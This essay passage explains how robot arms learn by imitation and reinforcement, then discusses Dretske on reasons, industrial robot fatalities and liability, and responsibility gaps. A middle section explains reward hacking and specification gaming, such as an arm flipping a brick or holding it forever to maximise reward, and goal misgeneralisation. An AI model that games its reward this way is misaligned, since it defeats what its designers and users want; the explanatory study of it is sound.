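Arm 4 learned by imitation. Training makes the demonstrators' recorded moves as probable as possible. In symbols, it looks for the *θ* that makes this sum largest:

*L*(*θ*) = log *π*(*a*₁ | *o*₁, *s*₁; *θ*) + log *π*(*a*₂ | *o*₂, *s*₂; *θ*) + … + log *π*(*a*ₙ | *o*ₙ, *s*ₙ; *θ*)

The policy is *π*, and *θ* is its weights, the numbers in the network that training can change. There are *n* recorded moments. At the first, the cameras and joint sensors registered *o*₁, the sentence *s*₁ described the task, and the person made the move *a*₁. *π*(*a*₁ | *o*₁, *s*₁; *θ*) is the probability that the policy gives to that move. The logarithm of a probability is 0 for certainty and falls towards minus infinity as the probability nears zero, so the sum drops sharply if the policy gives a very low probability to a move a demonstrator made.

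Nobody recorded correct moves for Arm 3. It learned by reinforcement, in which training looks for the weights with the highest expected reward. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, give the standard objective, which in slightly simpler notation is:

*J*(*θ*) = E[*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …]

Here *r*₁ is the reward at the first step of an attempt, *r*₂ the reward at the second, and so on. Each reward depends on the situation at that step and the arm's move. The discount *γ* is the one from Q-learning, a number between 0 and 1. E means the average over all the attempts that a policy with weights *θ* could produce, which vary because the objects start in different places each time.

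The 2017 paper uses a method related to Q-learning, with two networks. One estimates later reward, and the other is the policy, whose weights are shifted during training towards moves with higher estimates. The program also adds random noise to the policy's choices during training so that the arm tries moves that its policy would not have picked.

For Arm 4, people choose the recordings, the descriptions and the type of network. For Arm 3, they choose the reward, the discount, the sensors, the speed limits and where each attempt begins. Training then determines the weights, partly by chance. Popov and colleagues trained ten networks for each set-up, making the same choices for all ten and varying only the random numbers they started with. In one set-up, after a million steps, only a few of the ten could grasp a brick.

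### The arm that flipped the brick

In that experiment, a simulated arm, closely matched to a real one in the laboratory, had 7.5 seconds per attempt to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Rewarding the arm only for stacked bricks taught it nothing, because random movements almost never stack anything. Popov and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards for intermediate steps, such as 0.125 for getting the fingers to the brick and 0.25 for lifting it. With those, the arm learned to grasp but got no further. It learned the whole task when they also rewarded it for reducing the remaining distances. The final policies stacked the brick in 95.5% of 1,000 random starts.

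Several earlier versions of the reward went wrong. With one, the arm flipped the brick over because the program calculated the lifting reward from the wrong point on the brick (the paper doesn't say which).

Suppose engineers want a robot to stack one 5 cm cube on another. At the end of each attempt, they set the reward to the height, in centimetres, of the face that was at the bottom of the first cube at the start. This seems sensible because that face is at 0 cm when the cube is on the table and at 5 cm when it is on the other cube. The success rates below are invented, and a failed attempt leaves the cube where it was.

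| Move | How often it works | Height of the face if it works | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the cube over on the table | 90% | 5 cm | 4.5 |
| Stack it the right way up | 40% | 5 cm | 2.0 |
| Stack it upside down | 30% | 10 cm | 3.0 |

Training will favour the flip, which scores more than twice as many points on average as the stack the engineers wanted. More practice may not help. If the arm could stack the cube properly 80% of the time, it would average 4.0 points for stacking, still less than for flipping. If it could stack the cube upside down more than 45% of the time, it would switch to that, which the engineers don't want either. They could award the 5 points only for a proper stack, making the flip worthless, but then they might again have an arm that never scores and so never learns.

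The engineers wrote the formula deliberately, believing that a policy that scored well on it would stack cubes. The flip scores well without stacking them, much as Arm 2 followed its rule but ruined a bracket when glare caused a false camera measurement. But Arm 2's programmer could have worked out from her rule alone what a false measurement would do. The engineers could not have predicted the flip from the reward for height alone, because it also depends on the cube's shape and the gripper's strength. They had left the computer to work out what behaviour these would produce together.

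In another of the failures from 2017, the arm picked up the brick but didn't stack it, because the reward for grasping would stop before the reward for stacking began. The discount can make this the best policy. Suppose, again with invented details, that the arm gets 0.25 at every step while it holds the brick and 1 at every step once the bricks are stacked, that *γ* is 0.9, and that attempts last long enough for their end not to matter. Holding the brick forever is worth 0.25 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 2.5. If stacking means 14 steps without reward, it is worth 0.9¹⁴ × 10, or about 2.3, even if it never fails. In that simulation, 14 steps would take 0.7 seconds. The higher reward for stacking shows that the engineers value it more than grasping, but the arm gets the most discounted reward by holding the brick and never stacking it.

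### The right reward and the wrong habit

An arm can also learn unwanted behaviour from a correct reward. Suppose Arm 3 gets a point for every sound bracket it lifts, which is what the firm wants, but all the sound brackets in training were shiny. The arm could learn to lift shiny brackets rather than sound ones. If a supplier then switched to a dull coating, the arm would leave sound brackets in the bin.

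Engineers can tell this fault from the last one by scoring the bad behaviour with the original reward. Flipping the cube scores well, so the reward is wrong, which researchers usually call reward hacking or specification gaming. Leaving good brackets in the bin scores badly, so the reward is right, but the policy has learned something that matched the reward only in training. Researchers usually call this goal misgeneralisation. A better reward fixes reward hacking, and the usual remedy for goal misgeneralisation is more varied training.

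The arm may leave the dull brackets only because it can't detect them, which wouldn't show that it has a new aim. If it can detect them, leaving them may be better evidence of an aim of its own, since this goes against both what the engineers wanted and what they rewarded. The engineers could drop a shiny piece of scrap into the bin. If the arm lifts it out, shine does seem to be guiding the behaviour. Even then, the arm might be using shine as a sign of a bracket, as a person may find the salt by the colour of its jar.

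Arm 4 learns from demonstrations rather than a reward, but it can also generalise badly. Skilled demonstrators rarely drop things, so few recordings show what to do after a drop. If the arm drifts a centimetre off course, its cameras show a scene that nobody recorded, so its next move is less reliable and may take it further off. Imitation training gives it no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. If each of 100 steps carried a 1% chance of such a slip, only 37% of attempts would have none.

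In 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained one of its general models further on the robots' own attempts and on people's corrections. This addresses the weakness directly and makes the resulting behaviour less purely a copy of what people did. For factory work, the failure rate of such arms matters most. At the 95.5% success rate from the 2017 simulation, an arm would fail about 18 times in a shift of 400 brackets, and somebody would have to deal with each failure.

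### Many demonstrators and one order

Hundreds of people may have supplied the recordings for a model like Arm 4's, and they don't all do things the same way. For example, 100 recordings might show people gripping the same bracket, 70 by the flange and 30 by the bolt hole, with nothing in the camera image to show which they will choose. If the policy gives the flange a probability of *p*, its score on these recordings is 70 log *p* + 30 log(1 − *p*). With natural logarithms, that is −69.3 for *p* = 0.5, −61.1 for *p* = 0.7 and −76.5 for *p* = 0.9. The score is highest at *p* = 0.7, so training leads the policy to reproduce a split that nobody intended, even though each demonstrator intended their own grip.

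Some policies output a single average move instead, which can give a worse result. If half the demonstrators steer left of a post and half steer right, the average move goes straight into the post, even though every demonstrator was trying to avoid it.

Imitation copies people's actions but not their reasons. A demonstrator may have paused before each grip because her controls lagged. If Arm 4 learns to pause there too, her reason explains why the recordings contain the pause, but the arm has no lag to wait for. Nor do the demonstrators share an intention about the brackets. Most have never heard of one another or of the factory, so they don't meet Miller's conditions for acting jointly. The firm that assembled the recordings more plausibly shaped the arm's behaviour as a whole. If it discarded every recording that contained a collision, the arm's caution around obstacles partly reflects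 the firm's intentions.

The operator's typed or spoken order is the *s* in the imitation formula, and it expresses his intention by picking one thing out of everything the model might do with a tray and some brackets. But the effect of his words on the arm depends on how people described the recordings. If those people wrote "good" for clean brackets, an operator who uses the word to mean "free of cracks" may get a tray of clean brackets, some of them cracked. That result carries out neither his intention nor the intentions of the describers, who only wanted to say what was in a video. If he finds out how the model responds to "good" and types the word for that reason, the next tray does carry out his intention, though the arm sorts exactly as before.

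If the arm has a microphone, people can also give it orders without meaning to. When a visitor looks at a bad batch and jokes "just scrap the lot", the arm may start scrapping it. His words caused the motion and describe it accurately, but he didn't intend it. A visitor couldn't do this by accident with Arm 1, because he would have to edit its program.

### Dretske on reasons that come from learning

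So far, training has produced moves that nobody intended, but that doesn't make them the robot's own. Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) offers a way to tell when such moves might be. Ludwig (1993) explains the theory in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* before arguing against it.

Dretske distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. When the temperature in a house drops below 68 degrees Fahrenheit, the thermostat turns on the heater. The drop is the triggering cause because it sets the process off. The structuring cause is the work of the person who connected the wires, which explains why the thermostat turns on the heater and not the washing machine. Dretske held that when we explain an action by someone's reasons, we are giving a structuring cause, because we are explaining why she is organised so that a particular internal state leads to a particular movement.

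His other main notion is indication. A state indicates something if, given the background conditions, the state never occurs without it. Smoke indicates fire in this sense. Indication is common, and Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Robot Intentionality III* explains that Dretske found original intentionality even in a hardware-shop compass. But a compass needle doesn't give the compass a reason to do anything. On this theory, a state becomes a belief only when learning recruits it to cause some movement because of what it indicates. It then has the function of indicating that thing and can misrepresent it. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* explains that a reason also includes a suitable desire, much as it does for Davidson.

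When a designer wires a device, what the device's internal state indicates matters only because the designer knows about it. For example, an installer connects a thermostat to a heater because he knows that the thermostat's metal strip responds to temperature.

### The theory applied to the arms

In Arm 1, a closed switch indicates a closed clamp and triggers the first movement. A programmer set up that connection in line 1 because she didn't want the arm to weld a loose bracket, so the arm's behaviour reflects her reasons. Arm 2 is more flexible, but on Dretske's theory its behaviour reflects her reasons too. A number in its software indicates how far the bracket is out of place, and the arm shifts the weld because she knew what the number meant and wrote a rule that uses it.

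Arm 3 is different if its network has a state that occurs when a bracket lies flat in a corner. In training, that state came to cause nudges because nudging while it was active tended to lead to a lift, and it led to a lift because a flat bracket really was there. No engineer needed to know that the state indicated anything. On the factory floor, a shadow may trigger the state and make the arm nudge an empty corner. On Dretske's view, this would be the arm's mistake, comparable to a bird pecking at a red bead. Engineers would still have to inspect the network to find out whether it has one such state or several things that produce the nudge only in combination.

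The arm has a weaker claim to desires than to beliefs. Ludwig explains that Dretske identified a basic desire for a result with a tendency to build connections that lead to it. Arm 3 had this tendency during training, because connections that produced lifts grew stronger. Once the engineers freeze its policy, its connections can no longer change. Taken literally, the theory then gives the arm beliefs but no desires, and it needs both to have a reason. Dretske could say that the desire shaped the arm's connections during training and so explains its behaviour now. But we normally explain what someone does by what she wants now. A retired burglar, for example, may still check for open windows without wanting to get in.

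Arm 4's network probably has a state that occurs when a blue tray is in view, and training connected that state to movements towards the tray. As with AlexNet in Butlin's objection, that may satisfy Dretske's conditions. But the connection formed because the demonstrators, who could see the tray and had a job to do, moved towards it. If they had all reached for the red tray, the arm would have learned to do the same, because its learning responded to their reasons and never to whether it was worth having a bracket in the blue tray.

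Butlin distinguishes functions from goals. He thinks that learning from feedback can give part of a system a function, much as natural selection gives hearts theirs. Something doesn't have a function just because its effects help it last. A leak in a gas hose may last because the gas poisons everyone who comes to mend it, but poisoning people isn't the leak's function. The state that responds to blue trays does have a function, since training kept it for what it does. Butlin attributes goals only to whole systems that learned from the later effects of their moves. Arm 4 didn't learn this way, so it has no goal as a whole, although many of its parts have functions.

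### Objections to the theory

Ludwig thinks the theory fails even for people. Someone who came into existence five minutes ago, with ordinary thoughts, might open a window because he wants fresh air. His desire seems to explain the action perfectly well, although he has no learning history. Ludwig concludes that ordinary explanations by reasons aren't about the distant past.

If he is right, an arm built by hand with the same organisation as a creature that has reasons would have reasons too, and learning would no longer distinguish Arm 2 from Arm 3. Butlin takes the opposite view of a similar imaginary case, holding that a perfect replica of an adult, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent. His view is consistent, but it is hard to believe of the man at the window, who could explain exactly why he opened it.

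Ludwig also objects that the same belief can lead to many different actions. Someone who thinks you have insulted him may hit you, insult you back or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants. On Dretske's account, a belief gets its content by coming to cause one sort of movement, so it is hard to see how the content could explain the others. This is a serious problem for a theory of people. It is less of a problem for Arm 3, in which the state for a flat bracket produces a nudge every time, but that is because the state is so unlike a belief. Arm 4 is somewhat more flexible. It moves towards the blue tray after one order, while the same tray has no effect after another, although here the operator's sentence plays the part of the desire.

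Ludwig's deepest objection is that the content of the state in Arm 3 came too late to explain why the state causes nudges. The state came to cause nudges because it indicated flat brackets. It gained the function of indicating them, and so began to represent something, only once it had come to cause nudges. The earlier fact of indication explains the connection, and Ludwig asks why anyone should mention content at all if that history is the explanation.

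In that case, Dretske couldn't show that the content of any reason causes behaviour, in a dog or in a robot. So the objection gives no ground for saying that content causes the dog's behaviour but not the arm's. Arms 2 and 3 would also still differ, whichever theory of content is right. A programmer's belief explains why Arm 2 shifts its weld when it does, whereas the results of earlier nudges explain why Arm 3 nudges.

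### Whether the reasons belong to whoever gives the reward

The engineers chose Arm 3's reward, so a defender of derived agency will say that any reasons the arm has came from them. This is convincing about the arm's goals. A dog trainer uses a liking for biscuits that the dog already has, whereas nothing in Arm 3 favoured lifting brackets until the engineers wrote the reward and the procedure that responds to it. If lifting brackets is one of the arm's goals, the engineers chose it entirely.

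It is less convincing about the means. Arm 2's programmer had a reason for connecting the measurement to the shift. Arm 3's engineers had a reason for rewarding lifts, but none for connecting a particular state in the network to a nudge, because they didn't know about the state and hadn't thought of the nudge. So they can't have passed on such a reason. The flipped cube is an even clearer case. It resulted from the engineers' mistake, and they may well have to answer for anything it breaks, but they had no reason to flip the cube, unlike an operator who flips it by remote control.

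Engineers have other ways to influence how an arm does its task, and some have a large effect. Popov and colleagues found that the arm could learn from the simple reward for stacked bricks if many of its attempts began partway along a successful one, for example with the brick already in the gripper. They took these starting points from a policy they had trained earlier. Choosing where an arm starts practising, like choosing its reward, can lead it to a method that its trainers had in mind. Two arms with the same reward may therefore differ in how far their behaviour reflects their engineers' intentions, because a particular grip is largely the engineers' idea if they arranged the practice to teach it.

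Dretske held that a recipe for thought can't list other people's attitudes among its ingredients, because such a recipe wouldn't explain what thought is. He compared this to making "one person's candy out of another person's candy". He said that you can make candy that way, and the result is still candy. Arm 4's training includes other people's attitudes, since every demonstration records somebody trying to do something. Rewards can include them too. A scale that rewards Arm 3 by weight doesn't interpret anything, but if people rate videos of its attempts, the rewards depend on their judgements. Dretske's remark therefore shows that Arm 4 is a poor place to learn what a reason is, but it leaves open whether Arm 4 has any reasons.

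Butlin reports that in 1993 Dretske called genuine artificial intelligence impossible, because intelligence has to be a product of learning and nothing artificial could be that. Arm 3 makes this hard to accept. Engineers built the arm and wrote its training procedure, but it also learned to nudge brackets, so its behaviour seems to be both artificial and a product of learning.

### Learning before the job and on it

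Most of Arm 3's learning took place in simulation, before the arm had touched a bracket and perhaps before anyone had assembled it. Dretske's theory has difficulty accounting for this. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) describes him as assuming that a state can govern behaviour through its content only if the system acquired the state by suitable interaction with its environment. The paper questions this assumption by distinguishing between acquiring a state that already represents something and having a state that comes to represent something later. It suggests that engineers could load a machine in advance with states "destined" to acquire predictable meanings.

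If that is possible, an arm could leave the workshop with a state that represents nothing yet and comes to represent flat brackets once the arm is working among them. Engineers could then plan what a machine's states will come to represent, which would make the contrast between learning and wiring less sharp than Dretske wanted.

Whether practice in simulation counts may depend on what it is meant to establish. A pilot who has learned to land in a simulator knows how to land, and nobody credits her first real landing to the simulator's manufacturer. Similarly, Arm 3 nudges because nudging led to lifts in simulation, and that explanation still holds when the bin is real. Unlike the pilot, though, an arm that receives a copy of the policy did not go through the training itself. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil require an agent's actions to reflect its own past, and that past to keep changing as the agent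 acts, so a frozen policy fails their test wherever it was trained.

They are right that something important stops when the engineers freeze a policy, though it may have little to do with owning a past. If the supplier switches to heavier brackets that no longer tip up, frozen Arm 3 will keep pushing them against the wall all night, while an arm that was still learning would give up the nudge after enough failures. The two arms would differ in this way even if both had learned in the same simulator, so where an arm learned matters less than whether it can still learn.

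Firms still have good reason to freeze policies. They can test a fixed policy before an arm is used near people, whereas an arm that keeps learning may lose a safe behaviour as easily as a useless one.

### Why unpredictable behaviour is not enough

Learning robots often do things that their engineers didn't foresee, but the course of training suggests that unpredictability isn't a sign of agency. At the beginning, the arm in the 2017 experiment had random weights and added random noise to every move. Nobody could have predicted its next move, and it couldn't stack a brick. By the end, anyone who predicted a successful stack would have been right about 19 times in 20. If unpredictability were a sign of agency, the arm would have had more agency before it learned to stack than afterwards.

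The philosopher Victoria McGeer distinguishes the dispositions of mere objects, such as fragility, from the habits and skills of agents. A glass's fragility is not a skill, even though nobody can predict how the glass will break when dropped.

An arm's predictability also depends on who is predicting it. Many trained policies, including the one in the 2017 paper, contain no randomness once the noise is off, so the same readings always produce the same move. An engineer with a copy of the policy can use it to work out exactly what the arm will do from those readings, without understanding why. The operator beside the bin can only guess, but his ignorance can't make the nudge the arm's own, as with the visitor who doesn't know about Arm 2's camera.

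Agents are often easy to anticipate. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil mention a cat that likes pushing things off tables. Its owners can't be certain what it will do on a given evening, but they know it well enough to put the mugs away. The pushing is still the cat's own doing, even though it is predictable.

The engineers could test why Arm 3 nudges the brackets, which would give better evidence than anybody's surprise at the nudge. They could line the bin with foam, so that brackets no longer tip up when pushed against the wall, and let the arm learn again. If the nudge dies out, the arm was doing it because it helped with the lifts. If the arm keeps nudging at the same rate after thousands more attempts, the nudge was probably just a twitch that training had never removed.

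## Who answers for harm done by an industrial robot

If Arm 3's nudge broke a fitter's wrist, he would want to know who should pay and whether anyone deserved blame. In the accidents that courts and inspectors have examined, the answers have depended on facts such as who left a gap in a fence, rather than on who, if anyone, intended the robot's move.

### Robert Williams and the storage rack

Robert Williams, who worked at a Ford casting plant in Michigan, was the first person known to have died in a robot accident. In January 1979 he climbed to the third level of an automated storage rack to investigate a malfunction. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc.* (1987), a transfer vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him. The vehicle was a one-ton cart that moved castings on and off the shelves, so it may not have been an industrial robot by ISO's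 definition.

His widow sued Litton, the firm that designed and built the system. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* reports the family's claim that the machine had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. The jury found Litton liable for negligence and for breach of an implied warranty, and awarded $10 million. Litton then settled for less without admitting fault.

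Litton tried to recover the money from Ford, alleging that Ford had promised to train its employees and to keep them out of the rack unless the lockout, which disables the machinery, was on. *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (Levin, 1989) explains why the Michigan Supreme Court rejected the claim. Under workers' compensation law, an injured employee generally can't sue the employer for damages and receives statutory benefits instead. Ford had not expressly agreed to cover Litton's losses, and the widow had accused Litton of its own negligence rather than seeking to hold it liable for someone else's. The court therefore didn't need to decide whether Ford had broken its promises, and Litton's payment doesn't show that it was more at fault than Ford.

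The widow's case did not require anyone to have wanted the vehicle to hit her husband. People intended it to travel through the rack and move castings, but Levin describes the machine as malfunctioning, so its designers may not have planned that particular trip.

### Inside the fence

Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki plant in Akashi, Japan, died in July 1981 while checking a faulty robot. He had gone over a safety barrier that would have cut the power if opened, and he apparently switched the robot on by accident. It pinned him against another machine, and his colleagues didn't know how to stop it. The labour inspectors concluded that workers were not familiar enough with the robots and that the robots were not well enough regulated. Kawasaki removed the robot and put high fences around the other two. If the inspectors were right that Urada switched the robot on by accident,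 he caused its motion without intending to. Their conclusions concern the plant's arrangements rather than any one person's guilt.

An operator died in Michigan in 1984 because of a robot movement that the programmer may never have thought about. CDC's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* describes a robot that took castings from a machine, dipped them in a tank and put them into a press, in 27 steps lasting about a minute. A rail surrounded the robot, with an interlock switch meant to stop it when someone opened the gate. But the rail left gaps of 32 and 19 inches, and the operator got in through one of them or over the rail. NIOSH, the US institute for occupational safety, found that the robot's back end had trapped him against a steel pole, in an area he apparently presumed to be safe. The programmer intended the gripper to carry castings, and the back end's movement was a side effect.

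Robots made unexpected movements long before they could learn from experience. In 1987 a Japanese Labour Ministry official said that ten workers had died in robot accidents in nine years, six of them when a robot moved unexpectedly, such as by turning left instead of right (Associated Press, *Japan Workers Killed by Industrial Robots*). Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) analysed Japanese accidents and found that the most common cause was people entering a robot's working area for maintenance or inspection, where a fence no longer protects them. Urada's case fits this pattern, and Williams's roughly does too.

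### Baunatal and Goseong

In June 2015, a contractor in his early twenties was helping to install a robot at Volkswagen's plant in Baunatal, Germany. It gripped him and crushed his chest against a metal plate, according to GantNews' *Car assembly line robot kills worker in Germany* (2015). A Volkswagen spokesman said initial conclusions pointed to human error, not a problem with the robot (CBS News' *Robot kills worker at VW plant in Germany*). This was an early statement from the plant's owner, and Automobilwoche reported that the official inquiry was still open.

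Controls, Drives & Automation's *Robot kills worker at VW plant* (2015) states that the worker was reportedly inside the safety cage, and that the robot was not one of the light models built to work beside people. Nobody is reported to have meant the robot to grip him. Prosecutors considered whether to bring charges and against whom. DW's *Volkswagen* notes that the line had not yet been formally handed over to Volkswagen. The early reports do not name anyone as liable. The inquiry was weak evidence of a crime because, according to GantNews, prosecutors had to open an inquiry before they could release the body.

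The phrase "human error" can also mislead. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the way people blame a complex system's failure on the person nearest to it, who may have had little control. At Baunatal the nearest people were the man who died and his colleague. If someone made an error, it may equally have been whoever planned an installation in which a live robot could reach a person.

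The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the Baunatal death as unintentional and records no AI linked to the robot. It also classes the accident as "post-deployment", which fits poorly because the line was still under construction. The stage matters because an integrator may control a cell during installation, and the employer only later. The University of Würzburg's *Infobrief Strafrechtliche Produkthaftung*, a note on criminal liability for products, cites Baunatal, along with accidents involving a lane-keeping assistant and a self-driving Uber car, as a sign of new problems for the law. Baunatal is a poor example, because a man inside the cage of a conventional robot was in much the same danger as Urada.

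In November 2023 a robot killed a technician who was checking its sensor at a vegetable-packing centre in Goseong, South Korea. The first reports said the robot had failed to tell him from a box of peppers. Police then told reporters that it was a simple machine for putting boxes on pallets, and that he had approached it with a box in his hands, which probably triggered it. If so, it is misleading to say the robot mistook him for a box. A sensor that registers only that something is there can't confuse a man with a box, because it doesn't distinguish between them. People intended the robot to grip whatever set off the sensor, but they didn't intend it to grip a man. Police said they would investigate the site's safety managers for negligence.

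More recent lawsuits also concern people's precautions. In 2025 Peter Hinterdobler, a former Tesla technician, sought $51 million from Tesla and the robot maker FANUC, alleging that he was helping to take a robot apart in 2023 when its arm suddenly swung and knocked him unconscious. In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company, alleging that it had dismissed him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a skull. Figure denied this and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. Gruendel's employment claim doesn't require anyone to have been injured. But if a robot later injured someone in the way he described, a written warning would make it hard for any firm to call the injury unforeseeable.

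### "Robot kills worker"

Several reports on Baunatal had headlines saying that a robot had killed a worker. In *Robots can't kill you* (2015), the philosopher Ron Chrisley objected that such headlines verge on the irresponsible, and said he would have preferred "worker killed in robot accident". He argued that robots can kill only in the sense that a hurricane or a car can, but that readers will think of murder. He worried that people would then blame the robot instead of its designers and users.

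Chrisley also objected to the contrast between human error and a problem with the robot. He argued that a bad circuit board or a bad program would have been due to human error too, as would a failure to anticipate such a fault. Yet he accepted that some industrial accidents are nobody's fault. These claims are consistent only if people can make errors without being to blame, for example when an engineer relies on a test that everyone had good reason to trust.

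Another philosopher, Alva Noë, agrees that robots are dangerous machinery, not rivals, and says they are dangerous because they are "heavy and dumb" (*Our Robot Servants*). He cites the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who calls modern computers "overgrown pencils". "Heavy and dumb" is a fair description of the robot at Baunatal, but being heavy and dumb doesn't make something a tool, since a bull is both and still charges people of its own accord.

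The verb "kill" in a headline doesn't imply intention, as "Avalanche kills skier" shows. The objection to using it for robots concerns its effect on readers, and experiments give this some support, since people blame a robot more when a story describes it as autonomous. But Chrisley's alternative, "worker killed in robot accident", also leaves out who built the cell and who let a man work inside it with the power on.

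### Liability without intention

In civil law, an injured person can usually win without showing that anybody intended the injury. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, so the supervisor who taped down the gate's safety switch was negligent even if he meant the cleaners no harm.

A maker can be negligent in its design. LexPlug's *Prentis v. Yale Manufacturing Co* summarises a 1984 case about a forklift, in which the Michigan Supreme Court held that the test for a design defect is negligence, judged by weighing a design's risks against its utility. The American judge Learned Hand had given a simple version of such a test in 1947. On his formula, someone is negligent if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, times the size of the loss, *L*:

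*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose that closing a gap in a robot's fence costs $3,000. If the gap stays open, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody will die over the life of the cell, and the loss would be $10 million. The expected loss, *P* × *L*, is $10,000, which is more than the cost of closing the gap, so leaving it open is negligent. Even if closing it would prevent only half of such deaths, the expected saving would be $5,000, still more than the cost. Courts don't literally calculate like this, and many people dislike putting a price on a life. But the formula has no term for anyone's intentions, and it gives the same result whether the arm replays taught points or runs on a general model.

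Strict liability requires even less, because the defendant can be liable despite having taken reasonable care. In product cases, the injured person typically has to show that a defect in the product caused the harm. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that these objective standards suit AI systems because they don't depend on finding intentions in the machine. The people and firms that design and use the systems then have the legal duties.

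Criminal liability is harder to establish. Gless's German essay *Von der Verantwortung einer E-Person* ("On the Responsibility of an Electronic Person") starts from the principle that criminal law addresses human beings, who can cause harm intentionally or negligently and recognise that they are doing wrong. A prosecutor can charge an engineer with negligent homicide even if she meant no harm, but must show that she was personally at fault. If everyone took reasonable care, a firm may still owe compensation for a defect, but probably nobody can be punished.

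### Matthias's responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias gave the best-known argument that learning machines leave harms for which nobody is responsible, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He had both moral responsibility and legal liability in mind. In outline:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
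2. When a machine learns from its own experience, its makers and operators can't predict its behaviour well enough to control it.
3. So they are not responsible for what it does.
4. The machine is not responsible either.
5. So nobody is responsible.

Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that the usual ideas of responsibility could not bridge.

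Premise 1 is plausible if it means that people must control something to be responsible, but less so if it means they must control the harmful event. Suppose a farmer opens a gate and lets a bull into a crowded market. He can't predict whom it will gore and can't stop it once it is loose, but he is responsible for the injuries because he controlled the gate and knew roughly how bulls behave. An engineer who puts Arm 3 beside an unfenced walkway is in a similar position. Matthias could reply that she is then responsible for where she put the arm and not for its swing. The distinction is real, but it would make little difference to her, because people would still blame her for the injury.

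Premise 2 doesn't distinguish between predicting how often a robot will make a dangerous movement and predicting when it will make one. Suppose that in 100,000 test lifts, Arm 3 swung outside its marked area 50 times. At 400 lifts a shift, the engineers should expect this to happen about once every five shifts. They can't predict which lift it will be, but they know enough to keep people out of reach. They can also limit the arm's speed and force in ways that its learned policy can't override.

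The premise is more convincing if the arm keeps learning at work, as the machines Matthias wrote about do, because the test figures then go out of date. But a firm can freeze the policy or retest it every week, so if it loses control of the arm, that is partly because it chose to let the arm keep changing. The Japanese deaths also suggest that learning isn't the crucial factor, since robots with ordinary programs had already surprised people by turning the wrong way.

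As far as anybody knows, premise 4 is true of all four arms, because none of them can understand blame or change its behaviour in response. But step 5 follows only if nobody except makers and operators could be responsible. A safety manager may have ignored a warning, or a regulator may have approved a bad test. Some philosophers also hold that a firm can be responsible as a whole even if no employee did anything very wrong. When four or more parties are behind one weld, it may be hard to find out who did what, but that is a problem of evidence, and it also arose in Williams's case, which involved no learning.

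The argument does seem to work for a narrower class of accidents. Imagine that a firm tests Arm 3 thoroughly, fences it, retests it as it learns, and follows the best advice available. The arm then throws a bracket over the fence in a way no expert had thought possible, killing a man walking past. Nobody had the knowledge blame requires. This is a *gap* only if somebody ought to answer for the death, and people disagree about that. If lightning had killed him, nobody would think a culprit was missing. But the arm was there because a firm expected to profit from it, and many will feel the firm owes his family more than sympathy.

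### Closing the gap or denying it

Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of computing, gives an account of machines that leaves responsibility with people. In *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but not Moral Agents* (2006), she argues that computers are not moral agents because an agent's behaviour must come from mental states, including an intention to act, and computers have no such states. She still considers them moral entities rather than neutral objects, because their behaviour combines the intentionality of their designers and users with their own functioning. Designers build in a readiness to respond to inputs in certain ways, and users supply the inputs.

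Johnson's account fits the ordinary cell well. A 32-inch gap in a fence reflects somebody's decision about whom to protect, even when that person is no longer there. Her account is less informative about Arm 3's nudge. She insists that even very independent systems will be products of human decisions, directly or indirectly. But something can result from people's decisions without carrying out any of their intentions, as the flipped cube did. Her account still supports the view that people should answer for having built a system that behaves in ways they didn't intend. In a 2015 paper, *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, she argues that whether a responsibility gap opens will depend on how people choose to assign responsibility, and not on the technology alone.

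The computer scientist Joanna Bryson holds that people and corporations decide how robots act, and that calling a robot responsible lets the powerful escape blame. She holds this even though she thinks engineers might well build systems with something like emotions or consciousness. In her view, society chooses whether to treat a machine as a moral agent, and should not do so. One of her reasons is that punishment would be meaningless for a well-designed robot, because its makers could remove whatever part registered the "pain".

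The phrase "decide how robots act" is too strong for Arm 3, since its engineers didn't decide on the nudge. Bryson can drop it without weakening her view much, because the engineers did decide to train the arm by reward, and the firm decided to sell or use the result. Those decisions are enough to make them answerable for a good deal. But her view is partly a recommendation about what practice would work best, so it can't by itself settle whether some future robot would *deserve* blame.

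In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a special responsibility gap. He argues that holding someone responsible is a flexible process that includes asking for an explanation, attributing an action to somebody's character, and imposing a sanction. When one of these practices doesn't fit, another may, and he thinks some could extend to machines. After an accident, an engineer can examine Arm 3's logs and retrain the arm. But a widow who asks why her husband died may want an answer from somebody who can regret his death, which retraining the arm doesn't give her.

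Peter Königs asks in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022) when these gaps are supposed to arise, and why they would matter if they did. One worry is that firms will be careless if nobody is responsible. Strict liability partly addresses this, because a firm that has to pay for every injury from a defective arm, even if nobody is to blame, has a reason to prevent injuries.

In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that there are no responsibility gaps. If a harm is blameless, no blame is missing. Otherwise, people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. They think the real danger is a *control gap*, which occurs when a machine's control over its own behaviour leaves more risk than is morally acceptable. Their view implies that if the risk was acceptable in the case of the thrown bracket, the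 death was tragic but nobody did wrong.

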